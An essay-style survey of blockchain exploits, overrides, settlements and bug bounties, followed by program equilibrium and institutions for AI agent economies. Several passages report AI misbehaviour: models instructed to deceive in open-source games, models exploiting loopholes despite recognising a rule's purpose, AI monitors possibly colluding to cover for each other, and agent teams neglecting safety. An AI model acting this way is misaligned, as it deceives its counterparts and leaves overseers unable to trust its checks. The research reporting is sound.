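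In their model, a bank can't tell good projects from poor ones when it makes the first loan. Suppose each loan is $10 million. A good project pays off after one loan, but a poor one needs a second and then returns only $15 million. The bank would have turned down the poor project if it had known at the start that it would lose $5 million overall. But once the bank has spent the first $10 million, stopping means losing all of it, while lending again cuts the loss to $5 million, so the bank lends again. People with poor projects know this and apply for the first loan.

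Dividing the money between two banks can solve the problem. The first bank has nothing left to lend, so it must bring in the second and promise it part of the return. With a smaller share, the first bank has less reason to supervise the project closely, and the expected return falls to, say, $9 million, so a second loan of $10 million is no longer worth making. The threat to stop lending becomes believable, and people with poor projects don't apply.

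A hard fork resembles the system with two banks, because no single group can carry it out alone. A security council that can move money overnight is more like the single large bank. If the analogy holds, a community that makes rescues easy will find them harder to refuse. The mechanism isn't identical, since a fork is difficult because it requires coordination and risks a split, not because anyone supervises a project less closely.

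Dewatripont and Maskin also found a drawback, which is that lenders who can't easily continue financing a project turn away profitable projects that take a long time to pay off. Similarly, if every rescue on a blockchain is difficult, some good ones won't happen, and the Parity repair may have been one of them.

Punishing careless makers could harden the constraint, but Dewatripont and Maskin point out in a footnote that threats of jail may not be credible if the project needs the same people to finish it. In an emergency, a community often depends on the developers who wrote the faulty code to repair it. Maskin (1996) names ideology as another possible reason for soft budgets in socialist countries, which were committed to full employment. Dewatripont and Maskin don't deny that governments also wanted to avoid unemployment.

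### Code as a way to commit

People who can't trust themselves to refuse a rescue might want a program that refuses for them. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, make a similar case for ordinary business contracts. In a hold-up, one party spends money that will pay off only if a particular deal goes ahead, and the other then threatens to walk away unless the terms improve. The paper cites a dispute from around 1900 in which a cannery hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 a season plus two cents a fish. After the cannery had taken them to Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents. The trial court upheld the new wage and the appeals court struck it down, because it was hard to tell whether the fishermen had discovered a real problem or were exploiting their position.

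Businesses could prevent hold-ups with a large penalty for reopening the deal, but courts often refuse to enforce such penalties, and the parties tend to cancel them when they fall due. Holden and Malani propose a smart contract that automatically pays the penalty to random accounts and then publishes the keys so that strangers take the money. If a court orders the other party to compensate the one who paid the penalty, the program can raise the penalty by the amount of the award.

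This works only if nobody can undo the payment. Once a penalty has gone to strangers, both parties would prefer to have it back, and a security council would hear from both of them and receive no objections. If the council might agree, the penalty is no longer a credible threat. Holden and Malani therefore give defenders of "code is law" a good economic argument, at least for contracts between businesses that understand what they are signing.

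Holden and Malani don't recommend locking every contract. They say that parties who can't design a more precise mechanism should lock theirs only if they expect hold-ups to cost more than inflexibility. The costs of inflexibility include exploits, which Holden and Malani seem too optimistic about. They call the finickiness of code a negligible cost because programmers can test a contract in a simulation first, but The DAO and Uranium Finance both lost large sums to bugs that their makers had missed. They concede that a program can't make exceptions for honest mistakes, such as sending a draft offer too early, and that penalties only work if the parties have enough assets to pay them. Vatiero (2022), in *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, goes further, arguing that smart contracts may cost more to use than ordinary ones because parties have to adapt to events that nobody predicted.

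A contract can also be useful if one side is free to replace it. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021) studies a seller with one machine and a buyer who values it at either $300 or $100. Suppose the seller thinks $300 is 95% likely. She would like to charge $300 and never go lower, which would earn her $285 on average. But if the buyer refuses, she will be tempted to cut the price, so the buyer waits. The economist Ronald Coase suggested that a seller who can change her price quickly will end up charging close to the lowest value, here $100.

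In Brzustowski and colleagues' model, the seller can discard the contract in any period without the buyer's consent. She can still do better than $100 with a contract that keeps a secret from her:

1. The buyer privately reports a valuation to the contract. A buyer who reports $300 gets the machine at once with a probability of about 97%, for about $177.
2. If there is no sale, the contract offers a small chance of a sale in each later period, at the valuation that the buyer reported.
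3. The seller never sees the report, and she loses the information if she replaces the contract.

After the first period, keeping the contract is worth slightly more to the seller than selling the machine immediately for $100, so she leaves the contract alone. The paper's formulas give her about $171 on average, however patient she and the buyer are. The code doesn't stop her from breaking her word, but she keeps it because breaking it would destroy something valuable to her.

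This is encouraging for makers who want to keep the power to change their code. Brzustowski and colleagues list good reasons to keep it, including bugs, new kinds of attack and changes in regulation. They also note that 12 of the 15 most popular financial protocols on blockchains had keys that let an administrator intervene. But their seller can change only future terms and can't take the machine back after a sale. Their result therefore supports upgrades but gives little support for reversing completed transactions. It also depends on private messages, which the buyer would have to encrypt on a public blockchain.

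Holden and Malani assume a contract that neither the parties nor anyone else can change, while Brzustowski and colleagues assume only that completed trades are final. An override that reverses a completed trade violates both assumptions. Dewatripont and Maskin instead assume that the parties can always renegotiate, which is why the bank in their model can't commit to stopping.

### Taking from exploiters without repaying victims

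A typical override takes money from an exploiter and returns it to the victims. In the model, exploiters respond only to the chance of losing the money, and depositors respond to the chance of getting it back. A community can therefore decide on the two separately:

| | Victims bear the loss | Victims get a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The exploiter keeps the gain | No deterrence, strong reason to buy audits | No deterrence, weaker reason to buy audits |
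| The exploiter loses the gain | Deterrence, strong reason to buy audits | Deterrence, weaker reason to buy audits |

By these measures, the best policy is to confiscate the money and spend it on something else. But this would be very harsh on people who had just lost their savings, and victims who expected nothing back would have little reason to help trace the thief. Whoever received the confiscated money would also profit from every exploit, which would give people with power over the code a worrying incentive.

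A partial refund seems more sensible. In the audit example, victims could get back up to 37.5% of their losses and the audit would still be worth buying. A community could also refund ordinary depositors in full and leave the platform's makers to bear their own losses, since the makers decide whether to buy an audit. That works if the makers have a lot of their own money in the platform. If they have little to lose, refunding users will make them less careful, because users will no longer insist on an audit.

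### Settlements reward the exploit

After an exploit, the victims often offer to let the exploiter keep part of the money in return for the rest. The exploiter has already paid for the search, so that cost no longer affects the decision. If the exploiter took 100 and faces a 50% chance of an override that returns the money and imposes a penalty of 20, keeping everything is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 on average. The exploiter will therefore accept 40 and return 60, which is 10 more than the victims would recover on average without a deal. They gain because the deal avoids a penalty that would have hurt the exploiter without giving the victims anything.

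An exploiter who foresees this offer can count on 40 for a search that costs 5. An offer of exactly 40 is worth no more on average than risking an override, so the exploit would be profitable even without it. But the victims would pay up to 50, and every unit above 40 makes exploits more attractive. Even an offer of 40 appeals to people who dislike risk and might not have gambled on keeping the whole amount.

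Settlements do more harm when overrides are reliable. With an 80% chance of an override, keeping the money is worth only 4 on average, which is less than the search cost of 5, so the exploiter wouldn't begin. But once the money was taken, the victims would still expect to lose 20 and would rather pay any smaller amount. If the two sides settle halfway between 4 and 20, the exploiter keeps 12 and makes a profit of 7, so the prospect of a settlement makes the flaw worth exploiting.

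In September 2026, people who called themselves white hats, meaning hackers who look for flaws to get them fixed, withdrew 4,000 bitcoin worth $320 million from the Liquid Network, a bitcoin trading platform. *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how they negotiated with Blockstream, the company that runs Liquid, in public messages on the blockchain. They refused to return anything until Blockstream fixed the bug, then sent back $266.5 million and kept about $47 million, or 15% of the bitcoin, as a reward.

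Whoever took the money may have meant to help, since they asked for a repair and returned most of it within about a day. But someone with worse intentions could have sent the same messages. The next person who finds a flaw of this size knows that taking the money first can earn $47 million.

Other settlements have had similar terms. Eisenberg kept about 40% of what he took from Mango Markets. This happens to match the model, but we can't infer from it what risk he thought he was running. Spalletta kept a "bug bounty" after his first exploit of Uranium Finance, then exploited it again 20 days later for a much larger sum.

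Prosecutors charged both men despite their settlements. This makes settlements less valuable to exploiters, so some will refuse to return anything, leaving their victims worse off. But it also makes future exploits less attractive. Public prosecutors are better placed than victims to give weight to that deterrent effect, because they don't need to recover any particular sum.

### Bounties and safe harbours

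Makers can avoid such bargaining by offering a bug bounty in advance, and the bounty costs less when an override is more likely. In the model, a finder who cares only about money will report a flaw for 40 if an override is 50% likely, but for only 10 if it is 75% likely.

A bounty of 40 costs the makers as much as a settlement of 40, but nobody loses access to their savings in the meantime, and the makers set the amount without a stranger holding the money. They will often be able to pay less, since many people would rather report a flaw than commit a possible crime.

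Bounties also affect criminals who would never report a bug. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) builds on a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which honest experts and criminals race to find the same severe bugs. Only the first valid report earns a bounty, and the company patches a bug once a criminal has exploited it. With well-chosen, positive bounties, a company makes more profit than it would with no programme. Honest searchers remove bugs that criminals would otherwise have found, so criminals have to search longer for each success, which raises *c* in the deterrence model.

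There is some evidence from Google that larger bounties work. In July 2024 it raised the rewards in its main programme by up to 200% for the most serious bugs, after leaving them almost unchanged since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the months before and after the change in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* and found that reports of high-value bugs increased. Some of the additional reports came from existing participants who turned to more valuable targets, and others from a few highly productive newcomers.

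The total number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but Wang and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the higher rewards caused the increase. The researchers reporting bugs to Google also weren't choosing between reporting a bug and taking $300 million in untraceable money, so the study is better evidence of how honest people respond to rewards than of how to deter thieves.

Bounties don't help once an attack has begun. During the attack on the Nomad platform, people drained more than $190 million over several hours while white-hat hackers held back for fear of legal trouble. The Security Alliance responded with Safe Harbor, a standard agreement that platforms can adopt in advance. It authorizes outsiders to take money from a platform under attack if they send it to a named recovery address within 72 hours. They then receive a bounty that the platform has already set. Adopters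 include the exchanges Uniswap and Balancer.

| | Settlement | Bug bounty | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the parties fix the amount | After the exploit | Before anyone finds the flaw | Before the attack |
| Who gets paid | The exploiter | The first person to report the flaw | A rescuer who didn't start the attack |
| Where the money is meanwhile | With the exploiter | Still in the platform | Briefly with the rescuer |

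The DAO's rescuers would clearly have qualified for such an agreement, since they stepped in only after the attack had begun. The people who took the Liquid bitcoin would not have, because no attack was under way until they withdrew it. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* warns hackers that they may be liable if they break into a platform that nobody is attacking. It also bars platforms from changing their terms retroactively. This protects rescuers from the time-inconsistency problem, in which a platform is tempted to cut the bounty once it has its money back.

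An attacker could start an exploit from one account and "rescue" the money with another to collect the bounty. SEAL excludes anyone involved in the original attack, but involvement is hard to prove when rescuers can be anonymous, as some platforms allow. It therefore advises platforms to set the rescue bounty no higher than their ordinary bug bounty. If both bounties are 10, someone who finds a flaw gains nothing by faking an attack and takes on a legal risk. A platform that offered 10 for a report and 30 for a rescue would encourage fake attacks. SEAL's claim that adopting the agreement carries "little to no risk" is reasonable only for platforms that follow this advice.

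### Do rescues make people careless?

Almost all of this is theory. The studies above don't measure whether people order fewer audits, deposit more money or take greater risks after a rescue, so the size of the moral hazard problem is still unknown.

Another survey titled *SoK*, a 2022 study of attacks on decentralized finance (DeFi, financial services that run on smart contracts), collected data on audits, emergency pauses and reimbursements. Such records would be a useful start, but to measure moral hazard, researchers would have to compare platforms whose users expected refunds with similar ones whose users didn't, and follow both over time.

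*I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams* (2024) offers indirect evidence from a survey of DeFi users. Users generally didn't know what security precautions to take after an incident, and 16.4% of scam victims increased their net investment afterwards, some of them to try to win back their losses. These victims hadn't been refunded, so the survey can't show how refunds affect behaviour. But if losing money doesn't make ordinary users more careful, refusing to refund them probably won't either.

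That weakens the moral hazard argument about savers. The argument about makers remains largely intact, since they choose whether to pay for an audit and are much better placed to learn from other platforms' failures. Even so, Ethereum's community has refused rescues for years, and expensive bugs have remained common. There might have been more of them if makers had expected help, but nobody can tell from one blockchain's history.

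## Rules for societies of AI agents that can read one another's code

In most of the cases so far, people read a mechanism's code and then decided what to do. AI agents, programs that act for an owner with little supervision, can read that code much faster, and their own code may also be readable. If the ten programs that share a pot publish their code, each can check before registering whether any of the others will register twice. Game theorists have studied a simple version of this situation for more than twenty years, and it is one of the few parts of the debate where anyone has proved theorems.

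### Program equilibrium

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they play only once:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

You earn more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

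In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program. One example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so cooperation is stable without a court or a second round.

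Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both programs always defect, neither player has a reason to change. Comparing code letter by letter is also too fragile for practical use, an objection reported in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). Two programs that behave identically but differ by one comment would defect against each other.

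### Two programs that look for proofs

Critch and colleagues treat institutions as programs that outsiders can read, much as one company can read another's bylaws. Each program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, of what the other will do. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, while CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

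With a proof-length limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that the other program will defect is longer than that. With a limit of a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

If the limit on proof length is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect. One would expect the opposite. CUPOD looks friendlier because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects. Two DUPOCs also seem likely to get stuck, because each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

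The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then you can prove the statement. Take the statement "both DUPOCs cooperate". A short enough proof of it would make it true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. Critch had already extended Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, and that version guarantees that such a proof exists. It avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself:

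1. Write the sentence "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate."
2. Show that programs able to verify this sentence could also verify that both of them will cooperate.
3. Verifying that makes them cooperate, so the sentence is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove the sentence, so the programs can verify it, and they cooperate.

The same reasoning dooms two CUPODs, because a proof that both will defect would also make itself true.

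This result counts against the argument that published code gives fair warning. DUPOC's code is about five lines long. The audiences had the relevant training, the complete code of both players and about five minutes to discuss it, yet nearly all of them got the answer wrong. An AI agent with a good proof-searching tool would do better, but then the code gives fair warning only to participants who have such a tool.

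Critch and colleagues also suggest that two human institutions could inspect each other's policies and then sign a statement that both will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. But an institution's staff can change their minds after the inspection, so a smart contract that nobody can upgrade fits the theory better.

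### What the 2026 formalization proved

Critch and colleagues conjectured what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the length limit.

Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and the same swap turns a valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the words throughout the match therefore exchanges the two programs' roles and reverses both moves, which is possible only if the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates. The argument needs a proof system that treats the two words as interchangeable labels, and Duclaux and colleagues built theirs that way.

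With the payoffs above and a large length limit, the programs earn the following:

| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC earns | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CUPOD earns | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CUPOD never does better than DUPOC, so cooperating by default with unfamiliar agents is a poor policy for a program whose code they can read.

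Duclaux and colleagues also found that Critch and colleagues, in the earlier paper, had misjudged how one of their own programs, only a few lines long, would behave in one of the simplest possible cases. The program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", with the answer that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. In fact, given a large enough length limit, it defects against everyone. In logic, "if I cooperate, you will defect" counts as true whenever I don't cooperate, so a proof of the sentence makes the program defect, which makes the sentence true.

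The proof-checking software Lean verified the new results. Duclaux and colleagues produced the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months, mostly with AI agents. If proofs about small programs keep getting easier to produce, participants may be able to check each other routinely. Some questions are still open, including whether CUPOD cooperates with certain other proof-searching programs. The answer depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof system takes to show that it contains no short contradiction.

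#### When programs can see only part of each other

Real agents rarely reveal everything about themselves, so Duclaux and colleagues let eight programs play with partial information about their opponents. Programs that earned more became more common. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was worth cooperating with. When the required confidence was 80%, every simulated population ended in mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and in full cooperation if it removed 48%. When the required confidence was 50%, the threshold was only 7% or 14%, depending on the type of information. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, but it is plausible that agents need more information to reach cooperation when they require more confidence.

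A more general theorem in the same paper shows that transparency achieves nothing if each player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. The stable outcomes, leaving aside players who choose programs at random, are then exactly those of the ordinary game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. An owner can make such a swap by publishing one program and running another on a private server, and so can anyone who upgrades a contract after the others have read it. Publishing an agent's code therefore helps only if the others can verify that the agent runs it.

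Cooperation between programs isn't always welcome. Two sellers' agents that can read each other's code might keep prices high, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work might instead cover for each other. A designer might reasonably show each agent's code to an auditor but not to the other agents.

### Language models that write the programs

The theorems are about tiny programs, but most agents today run on large language models, whose behaviour nobody can derive from their code. A language model can, however, write a small program to play for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well this works, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

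In the first test, models read 239 existing programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were removed, and 84% when every label in the code was scrambled. Newer models presumably do better, but an agent that misreads one program in eight will sometimes cooperate with a program that cheats.

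They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy wrote ten successive versions, and from the second version on it could see the opponent's previous code. Some copies were told to avoid deception and others to use it. The deceivers did not earn much more than their opponents. But in a simulation where successful types spread, a population of deceivers was as stable in the prisoner's dilemma as a population of cooperators. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their score took over completely.

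These experiments are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they seem. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mainly in their first version, and later versions mostly reacted to earlier play. Each match lasted ten rounds, and repetition can sustain cooperation even between players who can't read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) stays closer to Tennenholtz's idea, proposing that a language model estimate what an opponent's program will do when a formal proof is impractical.

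### Adding an authority that can change the result

If a court or security council can change the result after the programs have moved, DUPOC's proof that the other program will cooperate is still correct, but it no longer guarantees a payoff of 3.

Say the authority looks for one-sided defection and, with probability *r*, resets the result to mutual defection, so that both players get 1. It also makes mistakes, and with probability *e* it resets honest mutual cooperation in the same way. Against a program that cooperates, the average payoffs are:

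- for cooperating: 3(1 − *e*) + *e* = 3 − 2*e*
- for defecting: 5(1 − *r*) + *r* = 5 − 4*r*

Defecting doesn't pay once *r* is at least 0.5 + 0.5*e*:

| Share of honest cooperation wrongly reset (*e*) | Share of one-sided defection the authority must reset (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |

An authority that catches six cheats in ten can therefore tolerate spoiling up to two honest deals in ten. More mistakes are tolerable here than in arbitrage, where mistaken reversals quickly drive traders away because their margins are thin, whereas cooperation here triples what each player would otherwise get.

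The authority doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. With *r* at 60% and *e* at 10%, a player facing a defector still earns 1 by defecting and only 0.6 on average by cooperating. Cooperating is better only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Participants need a reason to expect each other to cooperate, and readable code could provide one.

Two DUPOCs would cooperate without the authority, so its mistakes only reduce their average payoff, from 3 to 2.8. The authority does help participants that are too simple to check anything, such as a program that always cooperates. It would also help CUPOD against DUPOC, but that case is harder to judge because DUPOC defects for lack of proof that CUPOD will cooperate, not in order to exploit it.

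#### Including the authority in the proof

If the authority follows a published program that always gives the same answer to the same facts, the players can include that program in their proofs. They then try to prove that mutual cooperation will be the final result, rather than that the other player will cooperate.

A small amount of unpredictability in the authority's decisions is enough to prevent cooperation between programs that require proof that it will stand. Suppose the authority resets honest cooperation at random 1% of the time. No sound proof can then rule out a reset, so these programs will always defect, even though the authority was meant to protect their cooperation and is right 99% of the time.

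Programs can avoid this by requiring proof only that cooperation is likely. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with at least some probability *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two of these programs cooperate with each other at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is at least 80% if *q* is 90%. Their theorem covers only chance inside the programs, but the same approach should work for chance introduced by an authority if the authority publishes an accurate error rate.

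Human judges and council members have no source code to read, so agents would have to estimate *r* and *e* from past decisions. There may be few of these, as Arbitrum's council had never taken anyone's ether before April 2026. Published criteria for overrides would therefore be even more useful to agents than to people. Dishonest agents would benefit more too, because they could search for the most profitable move that falls just short of the criteria. An authority that is a language model has a similar weakness, since a party with access to the same model can rehearse its case on it.

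### What changes when the exploiter is an AI agent

Eisenberg and Spalletta both had names and bank accounts and could go to prison, but very little of that applies to an AI agent.

Speed is the most obvious difference. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them live and will have to set limits beforehand. Validators on Sui froze most of the Cetus money within hours, which was quick for humans, but agents could spread stolen money over thousands of accounts in that time. Delays on large withdrawals are more useful when the exploiter is fast. Makers can also use the same kind of agent to search their code quickly before launch. Some models readily exploit loopholes even when they can identify a rule's purpose, so makers should probably assume that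 some agent will try every permitted move.

Because agents can be copied, entering the shared pot under ten names costs an owner almost nothing. Banning a dishonest agent also achieves little if its owner can register a new copy for a few cents. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Overseers can share mistakes too, so a security council of twelve copies of one model would provide little more independent judgment than a single copy.

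Nobody can imprison an agent, and an agent without money can't pay damages. The remaining punishments are to penalize its owner, keep a deposit, or restrict its access to the system.

#### Making the owner pay

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make somebody answerable for an AI agent's actions. The first is to let an agent make contracts only if it is registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. They object that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. An owner who told an agent to "go make $1 million" could truthfully say they never imagined it would drain a lending platform. In addition, under the ordinary rules for human agents, an employer is liable only for acts within the employee's actual or apparent authority, and it is unclear what such an instruction authorises.

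This objection is much stronger against punishment than against repayment. An owner who did nothing wrong has no good claim to money that their agent took from other people's deposits. A rule that owners must return such gains, even when they were not at fault, seems fair and would remove most of the reason to send out a reckless agent. The rule fails if the agent has lost the money or the owner has vanished.

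The second way is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, which can sue and be sued in its own name. Hadfield and Koh note that the agent would then need its own assets that a court could seize. But if those assets are on a blockchain and only the agent has the key to its account, a court can't seize them without help from someone who can override the code.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further, proposing that agents have identities independent of any human operator, their own wallets, and a public record of past performance, so that they can trade without central intermediaries. But when such an agent exploits a contract, there is no owner to sue, so victims could recover only assets that someone is able to seize. As agents become more independent, their trading partners will increasingly want an operator who can freeze assets.

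#### Deposits and records

A deposit lets the authority penalize a defecting agent without finding its owner or going to court. In the prisoner's dilemma with 10% mistaken resets, the authority had to reset 55% of one-sided defections. If each player also puts down a deposit of 4, and the authority takes it from every defector it catches, resetting 27.5% is enough. The deposit serves the same purpose as the penalty in the earlier deterrence model.

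Deposits fail when a single move can be worth far more than usual. If one-sided defection yields 500 instead of 5, a deposit of 4 does little to deter it, and the authority has to catch about 99% of cases. Exploits create this problem because a participant who normally earns a few dollars may find a flaw worth millions. A deposit large enough to cover the worst case would exclude nearly everyone.

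A good reputation can also serve as collateral, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), because an agent loses future business if it cheats. This works only if owners can't escape an agent's record by registering a new copy. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might erase or falsify their records, and that permanent records have drawbacks. For example, an agent that once broke a contract by accident may not deserve a lifetime ban.

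### Proposals for agent institutions

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that many models of cooperating agents assume a trusted party who enforces commitments, whereas real mediators have interests of their own. They suggest replacing that party with smart contracts and other cryptographic tools. An agent can then either prove mathematically that it ran the program it declared, or accept monitoring and a penalty for breaking its word. In 2023 such proofs were feasible for models up to about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems therefore relied on penalties, which have the weakness described above. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss as an example.

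They also acknowledge that whoever orders the transactions on a blockchain can see other participants' commitments first and trade ahead of them, as the sandwich bots do. Moving agents onto a blockchain may therefore only replace one self-interested mediator with another.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more concerned with containing damage. They describe markets for AI agents as a "sandbox economy" and ask how easily trouble inside it can spread to everyone else. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents, with controls, possibly including human oversight, where it converts into ordinary money. This seems the most useful of the proposals for dealing with exploits. Mango Markets could do nothing once Eisenberg had withdrawn the assets, and a checkpoint at the exit would give people time to decide what to do. But honest users would have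 to pass the same checkpoint, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless.

Hadfield and Koh consider licences for agents that work in areas such as finance or law, and a requirement that agents trade only on approved platforms. These rules would make losing access a real punishment, at least if one owner can't collect many licences. They would also give whoever approves the platforms a lot of power, and defenders of "code is law" would object to that power for the same reason they object to outside override.

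*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes testing rules on simulated economies before anyone uses them. Designers could release simulated agents into a new lending market and look for unexpected strategies. A simulation can miss outside conditions, such as a thinly traded token on another exchange, so it would have been more likely to catch Uranium's arithmetic error than Eisenberg's trades.

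| Proposal | Main safeguard | Weak point in an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Binding commitments with proofs or penalties | Penalties too small for rare, very large gains |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Limits set in advance and controlled exits | Honest users wait too |
| Hadfield and Koh | Registration, liability and licences | Owners may not foresee what agents do |
| *The Agent Economy* | Reputation of independent agents | No owner to pursue |
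| *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* | Simulation before launch | Conditions the simulation leaves out |

All five are designs or research agendas, and none includes a test of whether its safeguards stop an exploit. Sun and colleagues call for experiments on blockchains, where real money would give agents a reason to attack.

### An experiment on who is responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how to organise agents, although its agents worked together rather than competing. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to treat at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between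 safety and cost.

A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. On Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less on two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of closing it. Across all five models, the estimated improvements over the ordinary team were:

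| Arrangement | Additional share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the team | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety specification that the manager writes and shares | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead, with power to change any file | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification together | 32 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Teams seem to have done worse than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer harmful results and fixed fewer of those they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The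 safety lead helped mostly by changing these behaviours. The specification hardly affected them, but seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

The results on other tasks were similar but less clear. When agents built a news recommender, the lead and specification together brought teams close to the single agent on four of the five models, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. When they wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise one older model's teams above the single agent. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family. A higher safety score also meant treating more patients who did not have sepsis.

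The finding about responsibility probably applies to published mechanisms too. A blockchain with hundreds of validators and no named emergency body depends on someone deciding that they are responsible for responding to an exploit. The experiment suggests that publishing a statement of the mechanism's purpose would help somewhat, and naming who has to act would help more.

But the agents in these teams all had the same goal, so none had a reason to deceive or bribe the safety lead. In a market where agents compete for money, a lead that could change any file would resemble the Arbitrum council, whose power to repair the code also lets it empty any account.
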